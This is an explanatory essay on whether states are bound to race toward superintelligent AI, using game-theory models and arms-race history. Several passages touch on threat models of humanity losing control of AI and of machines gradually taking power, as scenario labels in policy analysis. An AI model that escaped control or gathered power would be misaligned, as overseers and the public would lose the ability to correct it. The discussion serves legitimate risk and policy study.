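# Are states bound to race to superintelligent AI? Game theory and the evidence from arms races

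## The claim that states cannot refrain, and the game theory needed to judge it

A superintelligence would be an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically and militarily relevant work. No such system exists yet, but many researchers fear that people could lose control of one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and the public strongly supports developing it.

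Most critics of the proposed moratorium on superintelligence attacked its feasibility, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that models such a moratorium. These critics grant that all states might be better off if all of them stopped, but hold that each state still has reason to continue, so no halt could last. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to China's Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

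Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the case at more length in *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter *The free world must prevail* (2024). He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of a year or two would then settle any war, and perhaps even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. He concludes that any arms control agreement would be "extremely unstable", because states would be too tempted to break out of it and too afraid that others would do the same.

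His argument has two halves, one about gain and one about fear, and politicians voice both. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The same month he said he worried about the United States ending up in a very bad position if it did not win, according to the Romanian news report *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI* (Știrile ProTV). On this argument, a state must build if its rival does, or it will live at the rival's mercy, and it still gains by building if the rival does not, because then it is sure to win.

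### Three versions of the claim

People who argue that states cannot refrain from racing may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that racing is a dominant strategy, the best choice for a state whatever its rival does. A weaker claim is that racing is one possible equilibrium, in which each state races because it expects the other to, but would hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. The third is a forecast that states will race, whether or not it serves their interests.

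Aschenbrenner's sentence about incentive and fear conflates two reasons to race. An incentive to break an agreement that everyone else is keeping would make racing the dominant strategy. Fear of what other states might do is a reason to race only while the fear lasts, and inspectors or a hotline might ease it.

The forecast needs a different kind of evidence. Roussel and colleagues point out that game theory identifies which combinations of choices are stable, but does not predict which choice the other player will make. A government may race against its own interest because it misjudges the danger, or hold back when racing would benefit it because it lacks the money or its voters object. Forecasts of an AI race also have a mixed record. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers called a global arms race in autonomous weapons "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed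 ahead. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, argued that military competition in AI did not fit the traditional definition of an arms race. But that judgement concerned the AI of its day, and is weak evidence of how states would behave if they thought superintelligence was near.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Here the players are two states, and each can race (develop as fast as possible) or restrain (hold back). A payoff is a number representing how much a state values an outcome, including its effects on survival, prosperity and standing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A dominant strategy meets a stronger condition,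 because it is a player's best choice whatever the rival does.

With two states and two choices, each state has four payoffs to compare:

- T, if it races alone
- R, if both restrain
- P, if both race
- S, if it restrains alone

Each half of the claim corresponds to an inequality. "If the rival builds, we must build" means that P is greater than S, and "If it does not, we gain by building" means that T is greater than R. Racing is dominant only when both hold. If T is smaller than R, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, no matter how bad it is to restrain alone.

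R, the payoff to each side when both refrain, is easy to overlook. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Much talk of an AI race likewise compares winning with losing and leaves out what both sides would have if neither raced.

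### Four games

In the tables below, the first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's. The numbers are invented, and usually only their ranking matters.

The prisoner's dilemma has T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 6 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by restraining. Racing is dominant for A, and by symmetry for B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 4. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game, the prisoner's dilemma, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. Its name comes from a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately, each of whom does better by betraying the other. People usually have this game in mind when they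 say that states cannot stop.

A state might lower T from 6 to 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, if it came to think that a state that won by rushing could lose control of its own AI.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, but restraint is now the better reply to a rival that restrains. If neither player chooses at random, the game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if all of them help to trap a stag but lose it if one runs off after a rabbit. Jervis stresses that they may fail even though they all prefer the stag, because a hunter may leave merely because he suspects that another will misunderstand the situation or give in to temptation.

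A different change turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken. T stays at 6, but P falls from 2 to −2, which makes a race between the two states the worst outcome.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | −2, −2 |

In this game, each state wants to race if the other restrains and to restrain if the other races. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one state races and the other restrains. A state does well by convincing its opponent that it will never back down, but disaster follows if both stand firm.

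Finally, if P rises from 2 to 5, both states prefer racing together to restraining together, perhaps because each wants the technology for its own sake and sees little danger in it.

| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 5, 5 |

Racing is dominant in deadlock as it is in the prisoner's dilemma, but nobody regrets the result and there is nothing to negotiate.

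A single payoff separates the prisoner's dilemma from each of the other three, which ought to make anyone cautious about announcing which game the great powers are in. Writers often settle the matter by stipulation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI safety, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Those pairings are reasonable as illustrations, but they are not findings about the payoffs of any actual state. Formal models of the AI race try to derive the payoffs from estimates of the prize and the danger, and the answer can go either way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, get both a prisoner's dilemma and a game with two equilibria out of one set of equations, depending on whether the expected gain from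 getting ahead exceeds the shared danger. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most human cognitive work.)

### Choosing between two equilibria

Even if the race is a stag hunt, states may not reach mutual restraint. Suppose State A has no idea what B will do and gives each choice a probability of one half. With the stag hunt payoffs above, restraining is worth 2 on average (half of 4 plus half of 0) and racing is worth 2.5 (half of 3 plus half of 2). A should therefore race, even though mutual restraint would be a better outcome. Game theorists call mutual racing the risk-dominant equilibrium here, because racing is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to race or restrain. With these payoffs, A should restrain only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to restrain.

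That threshold depends on the payoffs. If S, the payoff for restraining alone, is 1.5 instead of 0, because a state that falls behind could still catch up or defend itself, restraining averages 2.75 and becomes the better choice. A then needs only a one-in-three chance that B will also restrain itself. Jervis thought fear of exploitation was the strongest force keeping states from cooperating, and he gives the debate over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. They disagreed about S, much as people now disagree about what would happen to a state that reached superintelligence second.

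### The security dilemma

Jervis also explains why states that want nothing from each other may still arm. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, which he calls the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but the navy Britain needed before 1914 to keep its shipping lanes open could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

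In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. When defence is easier, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the exchange dies down. The second is whether defensive arms look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and can infer something about a rival's intentions from the weapons it buys. Jervis combines the two variables into four worlds.

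| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even contented states behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible policies |
| **Arms can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Beliefs about technology matter as much as the technology itself. European leaders before the First World War thought that the offence had a large advantage, and they armed and mobilised accordingly. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been living in the doubly stable world.

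Superintelligence as Aschenbrenner describes it belongs in Jervis's doubly dangerous world. He expects it to overwhelm every defence, including nuclear deterrents. It would also be hard to sort into offensive and defensive kinds, because AI is a general-purpose technology, which the CNAS paper compares to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a weapon. It is uncertain whether the advantage would be so decisive, but a state that believes it would be will act on that belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the mere possibility of world domination by whoever gets there first could set off an intense security dilemma. It also warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in such a race. Jervis's two variables describe what states can do to each other, so the risk of losing control has to be included separately, in the payoffs.

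### Bargains that no court enforces

Cooperation between states here means that each holds back on condition that the other does, by treaty or by tacit understanding. No higher authority can make them keep the bargain, and, as Jervis notes, leaders cannot even bind their own successors. Restraint therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must expect to lose more than it would gain by breaking the bargain.

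A cartel has much the same problem. Two producers agree to cut output to raise the price. Each could then earn more by secretly selling extra at the high price, and neither can sue the other for doing so, because competition law generally makes such agreements void. The cartel survives only if each firm expects the other to notice the extra sales and raise output sharply in response, so that cheating would lose more in later profits than it gains now. Economists call this collusion, and firms can sometimes manage it without communicating.

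States could collude to hold back superintelligence, much as firms collude in a cartel, but the comparison has limits. A cartel profits at its customers' expense, whereas a bargain between states would delay the technology's benefits for outsiders but also spare them its dangers. A more serious difference is that a cheated firm can retaliate the next month, while a state that discovers its rival already has a superintelligence may be unable to. Repeated play, the usual remedy for the prisoner's dilemma, works only if there is time to respond to a breach.

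The terms a bargain needs depend on the game. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat on a partner who is keeping the deal, so it is enough for inspectors to assure each side that the other is complying. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, inspection alone does not remove the incentive to cheat, so someone must also be able to punish cheating.

### Superintelligence and robots are separate questions

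Some people extend the claim from superintelligence to AI-controlled industrial robots that would build, mine, move and repair things in place of human workers, including some that would make more robots. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics, and robot factories then to multiply until the leading state can produce billions of drones.

A state could still pursue superintelligence without automating its industry, or the reverse, and the payoffs differ. On his account, a state that is months late to superintelligence might lose everything. A state that is a year late in automating its factories would lose a year's extra output, which is tolerable unless the factories are doubling quickly. Factories, mines and power lines also take time to build and are hard to hide, whereas an outsider may struggle to tell what a data centre is computing. The harm from handing industry over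 to AI would fall first on the state that did it, unless the AI escaped everyone's control. Two states could therefore be in a stag hunt over superintelligence but in deadlock over robots, with each preferring to automate its industry even if the other does the same.

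## One-shot models: when racing is the best reply

The payoffs in the four games above are illustrations. Several researchers have instead derived payoffs from assumptions about the value of coming first, the speed a developer gains by neglecting safety, and the harm an AI catastrophe would do. In the models below, each side chooses once, so no side can respond to a rival's move.

### Trading safety for speed

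*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (published in *AI & Society* in 2016), presents the earliest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

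A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n when there are n teams. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(e × n). If μ/(e × n) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

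Two teams with full enmity and μ = 1 therefore settle at a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take every precaution and the chance of disaster falls to zero. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by being careless.

The authors did not expect what they found about knowledge, which is that it usually makes the race more dangerous. These are the probabilities of disaster for two teams with full enmity:

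| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Their own skill only | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak will take risks, since it would almost certainly lose the race by being cautious. When everyone's skill is public, the strongest team takes risks only if the runner-up is close behind, but those risks may be large. Full openness can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. More teams generally mean more danger. But if each team knows only its own skill and μ is high, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

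This result complicates the hope of calming a race through openness, since an inspector who checks that a rival is keeping an agreement may also learn how far ahead it is. But the teams in this model cannot make agreements, so information cannot reassure them that a rival is keeping one. They also cannot decline to build and choose only how carefully to do it. Even with these limits, full caution is sometimes the equilibrium.

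### The gain from racing alone against the shared danger

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, which can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, two states each choose between racing and restraint. Racing means "accelerated" development, which moves resources away from reducing risk, and restraint means "baseline" development, which does not. Whatever they choose, one state develops AGI first and gets a payoff of A, while the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained state comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either state races, the danger reduces both payoffs by c.

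The four payoffs are then:

- T (racing alone) = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R (both restrain) = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P (both race) = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S (restraining alone) = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T gives k − c, where k = (0.5 − x)(A − B). Here k is the improvement in a state's odds from racing alone, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. If k is greater than c, a state gains by racing against a restrained rival. Subtracting S from P gives k alone, so a state always gains by racing against a rival that races. Racing is therefore dominant when k exceeds c, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c exceeds k, the game is a stag hunt.

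If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, then k = 0.25 × 8 = 2.

| Shared cost | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| c = 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | −1 | Stag hunt |

The total value of AGI does not appear in k. If AGI turned out to cure diseases everywhere, raising both A and B by a thousand, every payoff would rise by the same amount and the game would not change. Forecasts that AGI will be worth trillions therefore support racing only if the winner keeps much more of the money than the loser. Since x cannot fall below zero, k cannot exceed half of A − B. In the example, any shared cost above 4 makes mutual restraint stable, even if a restrained state has no chance of beating one that races.

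In the stag hunt, a state that restrains gains c − k if its rival also restrains, and loses k if its rival races. It should restrain only if it thinks its rival will restrain with probability greater than k/c. This threshold is two-thirds at c = 3 and two-fifths at c = 5. Restraint is risk-dominant only when c is greater than 2k, which is 4 here. When c is between 2 and 4, mutual restraint is stable but racing is risk-dominant.

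Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments see the prize and the danger alike, and they list differing perceptions as a topic for later work. If one government thinks c is greater than k and the other does not, the unworried one will race whatever the other does, and the worried one's best reply is to race as well. Persuading only one government of the danger would therefore not prevent a race.

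### Why mutual racing never goes away

In this model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large c is. Both states suffer c in full as soon as either of them races, so a state whose rival is racing adds no further harm by joining in. It would do better to race even if c stood for near-certain extinction.

That is a strong assumption, and Abraham and colleagues say that the game would change if two racing states made a catastrophe likelier than one. Suppose A, B and x stay the same, but the danger lowers both states' payoffs by 1 if one state races and by 4 if both do. The payoffs become T = 7, R = 6, S = 3 and P = 2, and the game is chicken. If the reductions are 3 and 6 instead, then T = 5, R = 6, S = 1 and P = 0, and restraint is dominant. In general, racing stops being the best reply to a racing rival when the danger it adds lowers a state's payoff by more than k. Another RAND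 paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly argues that adding cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a series of games could create the conditions for cooperation.

Whether a second racing state adds much danger depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If every hurried project is a separate opportunity to lose control, two are worse than one. If the first superintelligence settles everything, only the winner's precautions matter. In that case, a restrained state that wins reduces the danger, because its careful project arrived before a careless one. Suppose, in the RAND example, that both states incur c only when the winner raced. Racing is then dominant when c is below about 2.7, and mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable when c is between 2.7 and 8. Above 8 restraint is dominant, so the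 trap that looked permanent disappears once c is high enough.

### Letting catastrophe outweigh defeat

Roussel and colleagues make the danger depend on the winner's precautions in just this way. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for the moratorium they model, and the preprint, dated May 2026, has not been through peer review. They use four variables:

- The capability gap, which is how far the frontrunner leads the laggard
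- The winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- The cost of losing control, C
- Uncertainty, σ, which determines how often the weaker side wins anyway

A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. A state that pauses runs no risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that races has a safety level, s, of 0.85, so its victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also adds 0.15 to the state's capability.

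With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equally capable states each have an even chance of winning if both pause or both race. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82% and the other state's falls to about 18%.

Against a rival that pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe victory from 50% to 69.5% and the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3%. Defeat is worth 0 here, so racing is better than pausing only if C is below about 1.6, meaning that the gap between defeat and catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the gap between defeat and victory.

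Pausing is much less attractive against a rival that races. It cuts the chance of a safe victory from 42.5% to 18.2%, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival will probably win. A state would pause only if C were above about 8.9.

| Cost of losing control | T | R | P | S | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
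| C = 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Both race, or both pause |
| C = 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. The Trust range is wide, but in most of it states need less trust than the name suggests, because pausing becomes risk-dominant once C is above about 2.9.

Their fourth world, Subversion, requires a gap between the states. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2, a little more than the laggard can make up by racing. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the only stable outcome is for the frontrunner to pause and the laggard to race. The frontrunner is likely to win anyway and has little reason to risk a catastrophe, while racing is the laggard's only real hope of winning. Above 3.6, both pause. A clear lead can thus make a mutual pause easier to hold than parity does, if the laggard also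 fears catastrophe enough.

The thresholds change a good deal with the other variables. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds at parity fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because luck has more effect on who wins and carelessness gives less of an advantage. If instead W falls to 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations somebody always wins, so σ measures only how much luck affects the contest.

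They also let C exceed 1, so that catastrophe can outweigh any strategic gain, and present this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. The departure is smaller than it looks, because rescaling the payoffs so that catastrophe is worth 0 and victory 1 combines W and C into a single number, W/(1 + C), which is exactly the older model's enmity. The thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. A state that greatly fears catastrophe therefore behaves just like one that does not much mind its rival winning. The new feature is the choice between two fixed policies, which allows two equilibria, whereas a sliding scale of safety gave one in the case worked above.

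### A slower race or a ban

When both states pause in this model, one of them still gets superintelligence, safely. At parity each has an even chance of supremacy, so R is 0.5 in every row of the table. The "moratorium" is therefore a slower and perfectly safe race. It partly resembles the Future of Life Institute's proposal, which also leaves room for development to resume. Because the model's moratorium is not a ban, the case for a ban has to be worked out separately.

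Suppose, then, that pausing means not building at all. Let v be the value to each state of a world without superintelligence, on the same scale, where 0 is defeat and 1 is victory. A state that pauses while its rival races now loses for certain, and a state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, which still has a 15% chance. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.15C, and a mutual ban is stable if v is higher than that. If v is 0.5, C has to exceed about 2.3. If v is 0, because a government thinks doing without superintelligence is as bad as losing, C has to exceed about 5.7. If v is above 0.85, the ban is stable even when catastrophe is no worse than defeat. So a ban might be easier or harder to sustain than a slow race, depending on how much each state values a world without superintelligence.

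The upper threshold disappears, however. A state that stops altogether while its rival races still faces the full 15% risk and gives up any chance of winning, so racing is the better reply for every value of C. Roussel and colleagues find that a frightened enough state would pause alone only because a state that pauses still wins 18% of the time. Without that chance, the RAND result returns. Mutual racing is always an equilibrium, and a ban depends on each side trusting the other to keep it.

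If a rival has stopped, a state that secretly breaks the ban has no need to hurry. The model assumes that full caution removes all danger, so the state could build slowly and be sure of a payoff of 1, and fear of catastrophe would not deter it. A ban would then hold only if states expected cheating to be caught in time, or valued a world without superintelligence as highly as supremacy. The assumption is doubtful, since nobody knows whether more time would make superintelligence safe. But the more a government believes that its own scientists could solve the problem given enough time, the more tempted it will be to break a ban.

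### When only relative power counts

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach the opposite conclusion. They call the arms race a prisoner's dilemma in which states cut their work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) to the minimum viable level. In their model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. Alignment work slows the growth of capability, so any state that does more alignment work becomes less secure.

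Suppose, for example, that racing gives a state a capability of 3, restraint gives it 1, and ψ is 2. Then T = 1, R = −1, P = −3 and S = −5, which is a prisoner's dilemma. But racing would be dominant at any value of ψ, even zero, because it always raises a state's own capability by 2 and the equation includes no downside to racing. The value of ψ affects only whether the states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If ψ is below 1, they prefer mutual racing, and the game is deadlock. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1, meaning that a state minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. Catalini and colleagues require only that ψ be positive, and they judge the outcome against a global optimum for safety that is not part of the states' payoffs.

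Racing is unavoidable here because the model has no term for catastrophe. If both states lose a further 3 whenever either races, the payoffs become T = −2, R = −1, P = −6 and S = −8, which is a stag hunt, with ψ unchanged. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, whereas misalignment is a prospective one. That may accurately describe how governments think. If so, racing follows from how leaders weigh a present fear against a future one, and they can change their minds about that.

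*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes both rivalry and shared danger and tries to measure how much each contributes to the speed of a race. The players are AI companies instead of states. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

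Companies in this model race both because they hope to win the prize and because they ignore the danger they create for each other. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in risk, but that share depends on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These figures are illustrative, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race as fast as they do in the scenario. Still, the figures suggest that narrowing the gap between first and second place (A − B in the RAND model) could slow a race at least as much as making each developer answer for the harm it might do to the others.

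Gan also examines what happens when only one company restrains itself. Its rivals slow down, but only part of the way to the pace of the common rule, and the risk falls by much less than if the rule bound them all. A developer that can choose any speed can respond to restraint by slowing down partially, whereas states in the two-choice models must either restrain themselves fully or race at full speed.

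## How large the prize and the shared danger are

In the two-state models, mutual restraint is stable when the danger that racing adds outweighs what a state gains by coming first. Nobody has measured either quantity, because superintelligence does not exist. Arguments about the prize rely on military history and on how AI companies work today, while estimates of the danger come mostly from surveys.

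### What it would take to dominate a rival

Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". Like Aschenbrenner, they argue that superintelligence would speed up research, and that faster research would lead to stronger armed forces. The first step has some support among AI researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

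Getting from faster research to domination is harder. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for it. AI must improve very quickly, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to build their own systems or sabotage the leader's. Superintelligence must also defeat nuclear deterrence, since nobody can safely dominate a state that can still destroy its attacker's cities.

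Some analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart these efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likens the whole discussion to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That comparison gives governments as much reason not to count on such a military advantage as not to rule it out.

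### How long a lead would last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would be enough to overwhelm a rival. If AI passes through numbered levels of capability, a state at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The outcome then depends on how far ahead the leader is, and followers have several ways to stay close.

If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up takes fewer resources than pushing ahead. A follower can also train its model on the answers that the leader's model gives to ordinary customers, which is called distillation, or steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very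 unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could get them to level four or five. A state about to lose could also sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them.

Even a model that nobody could copy would take time to turn into military power, because new weapons have to be procured and produced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that AI would quickly produce military dominance. On this view, military strength depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been too slow for AI to multiply them quickly.

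Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive. AI might improve the leader's security faster than it improves the thieves' methods. AI that designs better AI could also set off an "intelligence explosion", in which a lead of months would become an enormous gap in capability. They answer that such an explosion would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. But a higher risk of losing control is no reason to think that a follower could keep up.

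Short leads would make second place less bad in the models. In the RAND example, if copying and theft raised the value of second place from 2 to 6, racing would be the dominant strategy only if the shared danger was valued below 1, instead of below 2. But short leads would mainly benefit followers that still had an AI industry. A stolen model is of little use without computers to run it and people who know how to improve it, so a state that had banned AI development would find it harder to catch up than one that had only slowed it.

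### What a survey can say about the danger

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk of catastrophe partly on the 2023 survey, in which between 38% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Median estimates for extinction itself are often around 5%. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The 15% figure falls within the range of these numbers but is not calculated from them. The 2023 result does not show how far above 10% the researchers' estimates were.

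Respondents also give a probability for whatever future they have in mind, whereas the models require the part of the danger that comes from racing. If the risk were 10% in a race and 6% when both states were careful, racing would add only four percentage points. Roussel and colleagues attribute the whole 15% to haste. Calculating the expected loss also requires a number for how much worse a government would consider catastrophe than defeat, and a survey of AI researchers is the wrong source for it.

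There are reasons to think haste would add a good deal to the danger. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing for dangerous behaviour, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such tests are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails.

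Advocates of racing reply that safety research itself needs advanced AI, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing one would slow the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may be true of keeping AI under control, but they count four other routes to catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- whoever controls the AI uses it to seize power
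- a state starts a war to stop a rival from getting it
- a series of disruptions brings society down
- people gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do as they are told

Laws and treaties would have to deal with much of this, and faster AI does not speed up lawmaking. Several modest risks can also add up to a large one. If each of the five risks had an independent 3% chance of happening (an invented figure), the chance of at least one happening would be about 14%. The risks may not be independent, though. For example, evidence that AI was easy to control would make a takeover by machines less worrying, but a dictator with AI more worrying.

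### Whether governments see more danger than before

A mutual pause depends on how much danger governments perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception is growing. In March 2023 an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models drew more than 30,000 signatures. Two months later hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll that year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. That November, 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI in the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence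 until it is demonstrably safe.

This shows that many people were worried in 2023, but it is poor evidence of a trend, because Roussel and colleagues cite no question that pollsters asked twice. Voters' fears also don't automatically change a government's payoffs, and a government gives up very little by signing a declaration. A decision that required a larger sacrifice, such as abandoning a project the government believed would succeed, would be better evidence. There are signs of movement the other way in Washington. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a drive to cut the federal workforce in early 2025 targeted most of the government's AI staff for dismissal, including people working on safety.

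Even a real increase in fear might not bring a pause closer, because a government that comes to believe in superintelligence may raise its estimates of both the danger and the prize. The bigger the prize, the worse a catastrophe would have to be to make a mutual pause stable.

### Why a large prize implies a large danger

Katzke and Futerman argue that the prize and the danger cannot be estimated separately. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant these assumptions and ask what else would follow from them.

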